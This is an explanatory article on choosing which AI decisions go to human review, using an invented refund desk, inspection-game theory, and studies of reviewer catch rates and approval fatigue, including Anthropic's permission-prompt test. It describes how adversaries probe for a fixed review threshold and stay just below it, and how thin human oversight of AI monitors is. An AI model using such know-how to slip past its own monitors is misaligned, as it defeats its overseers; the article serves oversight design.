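# Random escalation to human review when adversaries probe for the threshold

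## What is random escalation, and why can a fixed threshold be exploited?

Random escalation is a way of overseeing an AI system in which chance helps decide which cases a human reviewer sees. A system that approves refunds, screens messages or writes code handles far more cases than people can check, so somebody has to set a rule in advance for which cases go to a person. The usual rule gives each case a score and sends it to a reviewer if the score passes a cut-off. This works well for honest mistakes but much less well against people who know, or can work out, where the cut-off is. One answer is to make the selection deliberately unpredictable, as ticket inspections and tax audits do. This has drawbacks, and whether it is worthwhile depends on who the adversary is, what they know and how many reviews are available.

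For each case, the system either acts, carrying out its own decision, or defers, leaving the decision to someone else. Escalation is deferring to a human reviewer. A detector, often a second AI model, gives each case a risk score, which is higher the more suspicious the case looks. Under a fixed threshold, the system escalates every case above a set score and none below it. The two possible errors are false alarms, where a reviewer's time is wasted on a case with nothing wrong in it, and misses, where the system acts alone on a bad case. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and the review budget, the number of cases reviewers can handle, limits how low it can go.

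In practice, capacity for human review can be tiny. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from Anthropic's disclosures that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs went on to review.

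A fixed rule can also miss many of an AI agent's failures when there is no adversary. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 cases. The researchers then tested a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent asked for human review, or if it contradicted a separate classifier whose score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. Only two cases met the rule. The agent had reached the right verdict in 39 of the 60 cases, so at least 19 cases in which it had not would have gone through without human review.

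### A refund desk

The discussion uses one invented example throughout. An AI agent decides 10,000 refund claims a day for a retailer, and people can review 500 of them, or 5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent pays every claim it does not escalate. A claimant gains $100 if a false claim passes. If a reviewer catches it, the claimant gains nothing and loses $900 in account value. Reviewers recognise 80% of the false claims they see.

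The review rate, p, is the probability that a claim goes to a reviewer. The catch rate, d, is the probability that a reviewer who sees a false claim recognises it, here 0.8. Multiplying them gives the detection probability, q = p × d. For a false claim, this is 0.8 if the claim is certain to reach a reviewer and zero if the agent pays it without review, however good the reviewers are.

### The ordinary rule for deferring

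Engineers worked out when a machine should hand over a case long before AI agents existed. They called this the reject option, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) traces its study to 1970 papers by Chow and Hellman. Chow's paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting cases in pattern recognition and related the error rate to the rejection rate. In *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi trace the rule to an earlier paper by Chow, from 1957.

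The derivation takes a few lines. If the system acts on a case, it expects to lose r, the probability of a mistake times the cost of that mistake. If it escalates, it pays c, the cost of a review. Suppose that it escalates with probability p. Its expected cost is then

p × c + (1 − p) × r

This is a weighted average of c and r, so it can't be lower than the smaller of the two. Always escalating when r exceeds c, and never when r is below c, therefore minimizes it. Any probability in between means sometimes taking the larger of the two for no benefit, which is why the rule is deterministic.

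At the refund desk, a false claim costs the retailer $100. If a review takes $5 of staff time and reviewers never err, the agent should escalate any claim with more than a 5% chance of being false. If reviewers catch only 80% of the false claims they see, reviewing a false claim saves $80 on average, so the threshold rises to 6.25%.

Chow's rule compares expected losses, so a cut-off on the probability of error gives the same decisions only when the stakes are the same in every case. A $2,000 refund with a 2% chance of being false has an expected loss of $40, while a $100 refund with a 10% chance has an expected loss of $10. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument for the outputs of language models, and recommends that reviewers weigh impact, cost and their ability to correct the error as well as its probability. At the refund desk, every false claim is worth $100, so this problem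 does not arise.

A review budget changes the penalty attached to each review, but not the form of the rule. If 1,200 claims a day clear the 6.25% mark and reviewers can take 500, the desk raises the cut-off until 500 remain. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that when expert capacity is limited, the penalty for deferring a case also depends on the state of the system at the time. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compared three ways of posing the problem: putting a penalty on each rejection, capping the error among the cases the machine keeps, or setting a minimum share of cases it must keep. They proved that the same form of rule solves all three. The machine keeps cases below a threshold, rejects cases above it, and uses chance, if at all, only for cases exactly at the threshold.

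In that setting, random selection only settles ties at the cut-off. Suppose scores are whole numbers, 480 claims score above 90 and 40 score exactly 90. Reviewing all 40 would exceed the budget of 500 and reviewing none would leave 20 places unused, so the desk picks 20 of the 40 at random. Shekhar and colleagues found the same need for random selection under a cap on the share of rejected cases, and showed that it disappears when no cases tie at the cut-off. Even with ties, the desk could review the 20 claims that arrived first and do just as well, because all 40 carry the same expected loss.

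### When claimants respond to the rule

All of this assumes that cases do not change in response to the rule. A smudged letter on a scanned form stays smudged wherever the engineer puts the cut-off, but someone making a false refund claim may write it with the cut-off in mind.

Suppose a claimant learns that only the top 5% of scores go to review. A reviewer will see any false claim in that top 5%, with an 80% chance of catching it, which costs the claimant $900, and a 20% chance of missing it, which gains the claimant $100. The expected loss is $700. A false claim just below the line gains $100 with certainty, so dropping a single place in the ranking can be worth $800. A claimant who can lower the score by changing the details (a more common excuse, a less conspicuous item) therefore has an incentive to stop just below the line. No reviewer will see the claim there, so the $900 penalty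 and the 80% catch rate have no effect. Repeating the fraud adds no risk, because the review rate below the line is always zero. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, warn in passing of attacks concentrated just below a fixed checking threshold.

The desk would be slow to notice the problem from its own records. Reviewers would still receive the 500 highest-scoring claims every day but would find fewer and fewer false ones, because the dishonest claimants had moved down the ranking. A manager could easily mistake this for a fall in fraud.

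The number of people who can get under the threshold depends on how much effort it takes to disguise themselves. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) models a decision-maker who announces a classifier and a band of uncertain scores on which it will abstain. Applicants, who want a high score where refund claimants want a low one, then change how they look to the classifier. The effort this takes grows with the square of the distance they move. Each applicant either stays put or moves exactly to the edge of the band, since going further takes more effort and gains nothing.

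In their worked example, true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, everyone above zero deserves acceptance, and acceptance is worth 1. Suppose disguise costs enough that nobody will move their score by more than one unit. If the penalty for abstaining is less than half the penalty for a wrong decision, the best policy is to abstain on every score between −1 and 1. No undeserving applicant will move far enough to cross that band. So a fixed rule can work even against people who know it, provided that disguise is costly and reviewers have enough capacity. But this policy sends a quarter of all cases to review, while the refund desk can manage only one in twenty, and it makes deserving applicants with scores between 0 and 1 bear the cost of moving up. The defence fails altogether when disguise costs so little that applicants will move more than four units, the full width of the scale. They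 then all reach the edge of the band wherever the decision-maker puts it, and half the decisions are wrong.

What an adversary knows matters as much as cost. Some adversaries already know the threshold because they used to work at the company or because the company published it. The applicants in Alkarmi and colleagues' model also know the threshold. Game theorists say a decision-maker in this situation makes a commitment, which means fixing a policy in advance and keeping to it, so that others respond to it.

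Other adversaries don't know the threshold at first, but they can probe for it by submitting cases to learn which ones go to review. They need some visible sign of a review, such as a refund that takes two days instead of two seconds. Probing works well against a fixed threshold because the same claim gets the same treatment every time.

An adversary who knows only the review rate, perhaps from a published figure of 5%, cannot target the cases that will escape review and can only decide whether to cheat and how often. To this adversary, a secret fixed threshold and a true lottery look the same at first. The threshold becomes predictable once it leaks, but each draw of a lottery stays unpredictable even if the company publishes the odds.

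### What "random" can mean

A mixed strategy is a plan that chooses among actions with set probabilities. In the review of AI decisions, "random" refers to several such plans, which behave differently.

A uniform random sample gives every claim the same review rate, 5% at the refund desk, whatever its score. No score guarantees that a claim will escape review, and the sample is representative of all claims. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes audits of research done by AI systems, recommends choosing some audits at random so that auditors can track trends. The drawback of uniform sampling is that it makes no use of the detector's information about which claims are suspicious.

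A review probability that rises with the score keeps that information. The desk could review 400 of the 1,000 highest-scoring claims and 100 of the other 9,000, choosing at random within each group. The review rate would be 40% for the high-scoring group and about 1.1% for the rest.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, study a rule of this kind for overseeing AI decisions. Their system uses a confidence score, where low confidence corresponds to high risk. It sends every decision below a confidence threshold to an auditor and spot-checks the rest with a small fixed probability. Without spot checks, nobody would learn whether the decisions above the threshold were wrong. With a spot-check rate of 2%, each error found by a spot check counts as 50 when the system adjusts its threshold. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share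 of errors escaping review settles close to a chosen target as errors accumulate, even if an adversary picks each case after watching the earlier audits. However, their guarantee does not limit the number of reviews. When spot checks find errors among the high-confidence decisions, the threshold rises and more cases go to the auditor, which may be more than a desk with 500 reviews a day can handle.

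The desk could also draw the threshold at random and escalate everything above it. For a single claim, this is equivalent to a review probability that rises with the score, as Gibbs and colleagues note, because the chance that the threshold lands below a given score is that claim's review rate. Over a whole day, however, the two methods can produce different workloads. To reproduce rates of 40% and 1.1% with one draw each morning, the desk would have to review nothing on 60% of days, the top 1,000 claims on about 39% and all 10,000 on about 1%. That still averages 500 reviews a day, but no real team could staff it. Drawing a new threshold for every claim keeps the daily number close to 500.

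None of these plans could beat Chow's rule if claimants did not adapt to the rule. When people do adapt, Geary and Gouk (2025) prove in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best deterministic one and is sometimes more accurate. That result covers only the best randomised classifier, and a poorly chosen one can do harm. Under uniform sampling, for example, the refund desk would pay 95% of the most suspicious claims without review. Some jurisdictions legally require college admissions to follow a deterministic rule. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) observes that this requirement is a handicap when applicants respond to the rule, but not in ordinary classification.

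## How often must cases be reviewed to deter abuse?

A claimant who knows the odds of review, but not which claims will escape it, faces a gamble. Let g be the gain if a false claim passes and L the loss if a reviewer catches it. The claim passes with probability 1 − q, where q is the detection probability, so on average it is worth

(1 − q) × g − q × L

An honest claimant gains nothing by comparison, so cheating stops paying once this expression falls to zero. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

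q ≥ g / (g + L)

At the refund desk, g is $100 and L is $900, so q must be at least 100/1,000, or 10%. With a catch rate of 80%, the review rate p must be at least 10% ÷ 0.8 = 12.5%. That comes to 1,250 reviews a day, but the desk has capacity for only 500.

If the desk spreads its 500 reviews evenly, p is 5% and q is 4%. A false $100 claim is then worth an average of 0.96 × $100 − 0.04 × $900, or $60. This review rate deters only frauds with gains of up to 0.04 × $900 ÷ 0.96, or $37.50. If reviewers never missed a fraud, that limit would rise only to about $47.

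The calculation treats fraud as an ordinary economic choice, as Becker treated crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. He also reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does. The refund desk example shows a small effect of this kind. Doubling q from 4% to 8% lowers the average value of a false claim by $40, while doubling L lowers it by $36. The difference arises because a claimant who gets caught loses the refund as well as the $900.

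The condition assumes that claimants know the odds of review and care only about the average outcome. A lower review rate would deter people who dislike risk, but people who underestimate the odds would continue the abuse even at a higher one.

It also assumes that claimants have something to lose. The table shows how often cases must be reviewed to deter a false $100 claim at different values of L.

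| Loss if caught (L) | Detection probability needed (q) | Review rate needed (p) | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | out of reach | more than 10,000 |
| $25 | 80% | 100% | 10,000 |
| $100 | 50% | 62.5% | 6,250 |
| $900 | 10% | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| $2,400 | 4% | 5% | 500 |

A claimant with a throwaway account is in the top row, where L is zero. Only certain detection would deter them, and they can open another account and try again. Reviewers miss one false claim in five, so even reviewing every claim would not deter them. Taking a deposit from new accounts would probably help more than hiring reviewers.

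### The inspection game

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed review rate. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, objected to treating law enforcement this way. Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella faces a chance of rain that doesn't depend on their choice, but a driver deciding whether to speed is playing a game with police who respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis called mistaking such a game for an ordinary decision the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The manager of a refund desk also responds, since reviews cost money and a manager who sees little fraud will want fewer of them.

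Game theorists call this situation an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to arms-control problems in the 1960s and surveys later applications, including auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. An early arms-control example, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), works out how to allocate a limited number of inspections among a longer series of events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

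The simplest version has two players and two choices each. The claimant makes an honest claim or a false one, and the desk either reviews the claim or pays it unseen. Neither knows the other's choice in advance. A review costs the desk $5 and a false claim that passes costs it $100. The $900 in account value that a caught claimant loses is assumed to make no difference to the desk. The average payoffs are:

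| | Honest claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Desk reviews | desk −$5, claimant $0 | desk −$25, claimant −$700 |
| Desk pays unseen | desk $0, claimant $0 | desk −$100, claimant +$100 |

The payoffs for reviewing a false claim account for the reviewer's mistakes, so the claimant loses $700 on average instead of $900. The desk spends $5 on each of these reviews and, one time in five, also pays out $100.

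An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player could improve on by changing alone. None of the four cells is an equilibrium. If the desk reviews every claim, the claimant does best to be honest. If all claims are honest, the desk does best to stop reviewing and save $5. If the desk stops reviewing, the claimant does best to cheat. If the claimant cheats, the desk does best to review, and the cycle repeats. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, shows that inspection games generally have this circular structure, so in equilibrium both players must choose at random.

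The probabilities follow from indifference. The claimant will mix honest and false claims only if both are worth the same, which requires

p × (−700) + (1 − p) × 100 = 0

so p = 100/800 = 12.5%. This is the deterrence condition again, met exactly. The desk, in turn, will mix reviewing and paying unseen only if both cost the same. If a share s of claims is false, a review costs 5 + 20s on average and paying unseen costs 100s. The two are equal when 80s = 5, so s = 6.25%.

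Chow's rule gave the same cut-off for this desk, because the benefit of a review just equals its cost at that point.

### Why a heavier penalty may leave abuse unchanged

The desk's review rate depends only on the claimant's payoffs, and the share of false claims depends only on the desk's own payoffs. Suppose the retailer raises the loss for a caught claimant from $900 to $1,900. The detection probability that makes cheating worthless drops to 5%, so the equilibrium review rate halves to 6.25%. The share of false claims stays at 6.25%, because this loss does not enter the desk's calculation.

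The heavier penalty deters fraud at first. Reviews then find too little fraud to justify their cost, so the desk cuts them. With fewer reviews, cheating becomes attractive again, and fraud rises until a review is again worth its cost. Tsebelis concluded that, for crime in general, the size of the penalty in equilibrium changes how often the authorities enforce the law but not how often people break it.

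Likewise, if a review cost the reviewer $2.50 instead of $5, the share of false claims would fall to about 3.1%, but the review rate would stay at 12.5%. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a strategic incentive effect, where one side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour.

All this assumes the desk can freely set its review rate, but the actual refund desk has staff to review at most 5% of claims. That is well short of 12.5%, so every claimant in the game gains by cheating. An organisation short of reviewers can still deter much of the abuse with a heavier penalty. If the retailer raised L above $2,400, a 5% review rate would be more than enough, and the equilibrium share of false claims would fall from 100% to 6.25%.

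The penalty must also not change the reviewer's own payoffs. If the desk kept a $50 fine from each claimant it caught, reviewing would become more rewarding, and the equilibrium share of false claims would fall to about 4.2%. If the desk instead paid a $5 bonus to every honest claimant it reviewed, reviews would cost more, and the share of false claims would rise to nearly 12%. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) describes a laboratory test of the predictions that fines reduce violations and bonuses encourage them. Fines did deter people in the experiment.

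Other critics thought the game was too simple. In an exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco argued that the players should meet repeatedly instead of once, and Ordeshook argued that two players were too few. Tsebelis defended his analysis. Bianco's point seems fair for a refund desk, which is open every day and might keep reviewing through a quiet month to protect its reputation.

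### Committing to a review rate

The desk does much better if it can commit to a review rate. Michael Maschler analysed this arrangement, now called inspector leadership, in 1966. The inspector announces a review probability and decides when to inspect by using a "roulette wheel" or another device whose odds the other side can verify.

Claimants cheat if the desk commits to a review rate below 12.5%, and are honest at any higher rate, so reviews beyond 12.5% are wasted. The desk's best choice is therefore 12.5%, the same rate it would have used without commitment, but now the claimants stay honest. Von Stengel proves this for any two-by-two game with the same circular structure, provided the inspector prefers the other side to be honest at that rate. The inspector gains from committing, and the other side is no worse off.

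Without commitment, and with enough reviewers, the desk loses $6.25 a claim to fraud and review costs combined, or $62,500 a day. Commitment reduces this to $6,250 a day, all of it for 1,250 reviews.

At exactly 12.5%, though, a claimant has no reason to prefer honesty, because a false claim is worth zero on average. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what suits the leader. Von Stengel argues that this is justified because the leader could always raise the rate slightly and make honesty strictly better. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove that for almost every set of payoffs the leader might have, the best commitment is either a single fixed action or a mixed strategy like this one, where the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. If every claimant at the refund desk chose that other reply at 12.5%,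 the desk would lose about $91 a claim instead of 63 cents.

So the desk should review claims somewhat more often than the condition strictly requires. Each extra percentage point costs $500 a day and makes a false claim worth $8 less. Raising the rate to 13.5% would also allow for a small error in the estimated catch rate, since reviewers who caught 75% of false claims instead of 80% would need a review rate of 13.3%.

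Keeping the commitment is the difficult part. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) sets out two requirements: the leader cannot go back on the commitment, and the follower sees it before acting. After a year of success, the desk would still be paying for 1,250 reviews a day that find nothing. The manager could cancel tomorrow's reviews, save $6,250 and lose nothing, provided that no claimant found out. The same would be true the next day, but if claimants come to expect cancellations, the commitment is gone and the losses return. A manager who judges reviewers by how much fraud they find will be especially tempted to cancel, because they find the least when deterrence is working. Finding nothing also doesn't prove that deterrence is working, since reviewers who miss most of the fraud would report much the same thing.

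A commitment also loses its force once the inspections have visibly run out. In Dresher's game, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the other side can count the visits. With one inspection to use over five days, a single intended violation, and a penalty equal to the gain, von Stengel's solution is to visit on each of the first four days with probability 1/6 and on the last day with probability 1/3. The last day gets more weight because an unused visit still threatens a violator, who is safe for the rest of the week once it has been made. Even when the inspector commits to a strategy in advance, a version called inspector leadership, the other side obeys the rules only while inspections remain and then breaks them at every opportunity. Likewise, a dishonest claimant who learned that the desk had used up its 500 reviews by three in the afternoon could cheat without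 risk until midnight.

Inspections can sometimes be predictable and still deter abuse. Wagner and Knoepfle's *Relational enforcement* (2021) models a firm that stays in or out of compliance for long stretches and switches at random times, at a rate that depends on its effort. The firm can also report its own lapses. In this model, the inspector achieves the highest possible compliance with regular, predictable inspections, probably because the firm can't fix problems the night before a visit. A refund claim, by contrast, takes seconds, so a claimant who knew that reviews happened on Mondays would cheat on another day.

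### How people play the game

Real people may not work out mixed strategies, and several researchers have tested whether they behave as if they did. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) introduced an experimental design for testing the penalty paradox. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments with 196 people in Leipzig.

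Participants first earned money in a quiz. They then played 30 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Two members of each group could steal from each other, and each had an inspector. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspectors spent 5 points on each inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, rising halfway through the first experiment and falling halfway through the second. A caught thief kept the 5-point gain, so the net loss was either 1 point or 20. The deterrence condition gives inspection rates of 5/6 (83%) for the low fine and 5/25 (20%) for the high one. The predicted rate of theft was 50% under both fines. The ranges below cover the middle half of the rounds.

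| | Equilibrium | Fine went up | Fine went down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, low fine | 50% | 54–66% | 64–72% |
| Theft, high fine | 50% | 33–46% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, low fine | 83% | 48–56% | 54–64% |
| Inspection, high fine | 20% | 31–40% | 42–56% |

Inspectors inspected less often when the fine was high, as Tsebelis would expect, but the drop was much smaller than the theory predicts. Theft also fell, which the theory rules out. So the paradox seems to describe a real tendency among inspectors, but one too weak to cancel the deterrent effect of a heavier fine.

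The results also suggest that the deterrence condition is less sharp than the formula implies. Under the low fine, inspectors checked about half the time, so a theft gained about 2 points on average, yet people chose not to steal roughly a third of the time. Under the high fine, a theft lost 2.75 points on average even at an inspection rate of 31%, yet people still stole at least a third of the time. Rauhut and Junker reproduced this pattern in a simulation where about half of each decision was random noise.

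Inspectors in the Leipzig experiment learned after every round whether their participant had stolen, even if they had not inspected. Staff at a refund desk don't find out about the false claims they approve without review, so they would be slower to notice a fall in fraud and slower to reduce their reviews.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, based on whether earlier inspections had found them complying. Here too, compliance changed less sharply than the underlying model predicted, and the researchers again attributed this to bounded rationality.

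*An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis* reports an experiment in which participants could steal from one another under varying probabilities and severities of punishment. In comparisons across participants, stronger deterrent incentives led to more stealing, except when the incentives were very strong. Selfish participants stole less as the incentives grew, as Becker would expect, but fair-minded participants stole more, perhaps because the threat of punishment made honesty feel less like their own choice. A weak and conspicuous review programme might therefore do worse than none if most claimants are honest to begin with, although a laboratory game with small sums is thin evidence for that.

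These findings mean that a 5% review rate at the refund desk would probably stop some false $100 claims, even though it should stop none according to the formula. A 12.5% rate would leave some people cheating.

### Deterrence and prevention

At a 12.5% review rate, the probability of detecting a false claim is 10%, so if undeterred claimants submit 100 false claims, about 90 will pass. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, describes an inspector as having two aims: to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. A review rate only just high enough to deter violations does very little to detect the ones that still happen.

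The retailer can tolerate this because each false claim that passes costs $100, and it can afford a few dozen. Other harms are too serious to allow even a few. Von Stengel gives the example of someone who steals nuclear material in several small thefts, where the most valuable theft is the one that completes a bomb. An inspector who caught nine in ten such thieves would still fail, because the tenth could complete a bomb.

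In cases like this the organisation needs prevention, meaning that the bad action must never go through, whatever the person attempting it expects to gain or lose. The relevant number is then the probability that a bad case passes, 1 − q, and keeping it below 1% requires a detection probability above 99%. With a catch rate of 80%, the refund desk could not achieve that even by reviewing every claim, because one false claim in five would still pass. It would need better reviewers, several independent checks on each case, or a system that could not take the action at all.

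Sampling also fails to deter abuse when the stakes are high enough. If a false claim could gain $10 million and the claimant still had only $900 to lose, the deterrence condition would require a detection probability above 99.99%.

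## How much does a human reviewer catch?

The refund desk example has so far assumed that reviewers recognise 80% of the false claims they see. A false claim that a reviewer approves earns the claimant the same $100 as one the agent pays without review, so halving this catch rate weakens deterrence exactly as much as halving the number of reviews. The review rate needed to deter a false $100 claim is 10% divided by the catch rate, so if reviewers catch fewer than 10% of the false claims they see, even reviewing every claim would not deter it.

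### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people judge these requests. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

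The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a classifier that checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout the sessions.

The table applies these catch rates to the refund desk, purely as an illustration.

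| Catch rate | Where it comes from | Review rate needed | Reviews a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | automated classifier | 11.2% | 1,120 |
| 80% | assumed so far | 12.5% | 1,250 |
| 17% | testers, early in a session | 58.8% | 5,880 |
| 13.6% | testers, all sessions | 73.5% | 7,350 |
| 5% | testers, after 50 or more prompts | out of reach | more than 10,000 |

With 500 reviews a day, a false claim earns the claimant about $93 on average if reviewers catch 13.6% of the false claims they review, compared with $60 if they catch 80%. To deter false claims at the lower catch rate without adding reviews, the retailer would have to raise the loss for a caught claimant to about $14,600.

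The 13.6% may not hold in other settings. The testers were approving prompts in the middle of another job, had no code of their own at stake, and were not trained reviewers. Some of the decline within sessions might also reflect who was tested late, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But even if trained reviewers did four times as well, they would catch about 54%, and the desk would still have to review 18% of claims.

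Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, because most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they do object when a question seems worth their time. But a plan offers more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how many problems users catch either.

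People who face a long run of approval requests stop reading them closely, a problem usually called approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?*, a study of software practitioners, warns designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Some users stop answering requests altogether, and according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

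People did much better in an experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who were asked to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. The two studies differ in many ways, most notably in how common bad actions were. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were bad, while Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command in a whole session.

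### Why people miss rare things

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his co-authors reported that people searching through images miss more targets when targets are rare. Many later experiments have reproduced this "low-prevalence effect". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each comparison, targets appeared in 1% to 30% of images in one search and in about half of images in the other. In some of the experiments the paper cites, rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

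The pooled data separate two possible causes. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell targets from harmless items, and the decision criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Sensitivity hardly changed, but the criterion moved by about 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Smaller studies found larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated that figure. So a reviewer who rarely sees fraud can still recognise it but wants more proof before objecting. Attention also plays a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

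Experts also miss more when what they're looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The comparison isn't perfect, since the second reading took place in a laboratory and no patient's care depended on it. But that difference should, if anything, have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic, where they missed more cancers.

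At the refund desk, a fall in the catch rate from 88% to 70% would raise the necessary review rate from 11.4% to 14.3%. The extra reviewing would be significant but manageable, and far less serious than the collapse among Anthropic's testers. The effect may be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

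Random escalation adds to the problem because most of the cases it selects are innocent. Suppose that one in five of the highest-scoring refund claims is false, but only one in a hundred of the rest. If the desk reviews the top 500 claims each day, its reviewers see 100 false ones. If it replaces half of those 500 with random claims from the rest, they see about 52, and the share of reviewed claims that are false drops from 20% to about 10%. The reviewers may then become less suspicious of every claim, including the high-scoring ones, so the desk probably shouldn't tell them which claims were chosen at random.

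Successful deterrence also makes fraud rarer. If committing to a 12.5% review rate nearly eliminates false claims, but the catch rate then slips from 80% to 70%, the detection probability falls to 8.75% and cheating pays again. The desk should therefore set its review rate using the catch rate its reviewers achieve when fraud is rare.

The laboratory figures may overstate the effect for refund reviewers, who seldom learn whether their decisions were right. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger effect when participants got this feedback after every image, since most of it confirmed that there was nothing to find.

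### Planted test cases

Real threats are rare, so airports add fake ones. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Many countries require it. It gives screeners more to find and measures their catch rate, which an organisation can't work out from real cases because it never learns about most of its misses. At the refund desk, 100 planted false claims would measure an 80% catch rate to within about eight percentage points.

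Planted test cases measure a reviewer's catch rate accurately only if they look real. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from an airport where screeners detected 88% of them. About a third of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws will score well without getting better at finding guns, so the 88% may overstate their ability to detect real threats. A planted refund claim from an account with no purchase history would have the same weakness.

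Planted cases can also improve detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search displays of letters for a rare T or O and added displays that always contained one. In an eye-tracking version, the hit rate on ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other one. Planting only familiar frauds therefore probably won't make reviewers better at noticing new ones.

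Planted cases also use up reviews. They made up a quarter of the displays in Becker and colleagues' design. If the refund desk gave up a quarter of its 500 places for the same proportional gain, it would catch about 17% fewer real frauds. On these figures, planted cases increase the number of real frauds caught only if they take up less than about 10% of the places, assuming that fewer planted cases work just as well. A few are worth including to measure how much reviewers catch, even if they don't increase the catch.

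Another option is to concentrate the practice in bursts. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with many threats in the fourth set and few in the others. The screeners were better at detecting threats in the fourth set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that they also produced more false alarms.

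### Shorter shifts and fuller reviews

Reviewers can be rotated to counter fatigue, but there is little evidence for any particular schedule. American airport screeners have worked at the X-ray machine for no more than 30 minutes at a time, and Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) could not establish where that limit came from. Rotation alone would not have solved the problem for Anthropic's testers, who would have caught only 17% even if they had all stayed as alert as they were early on.

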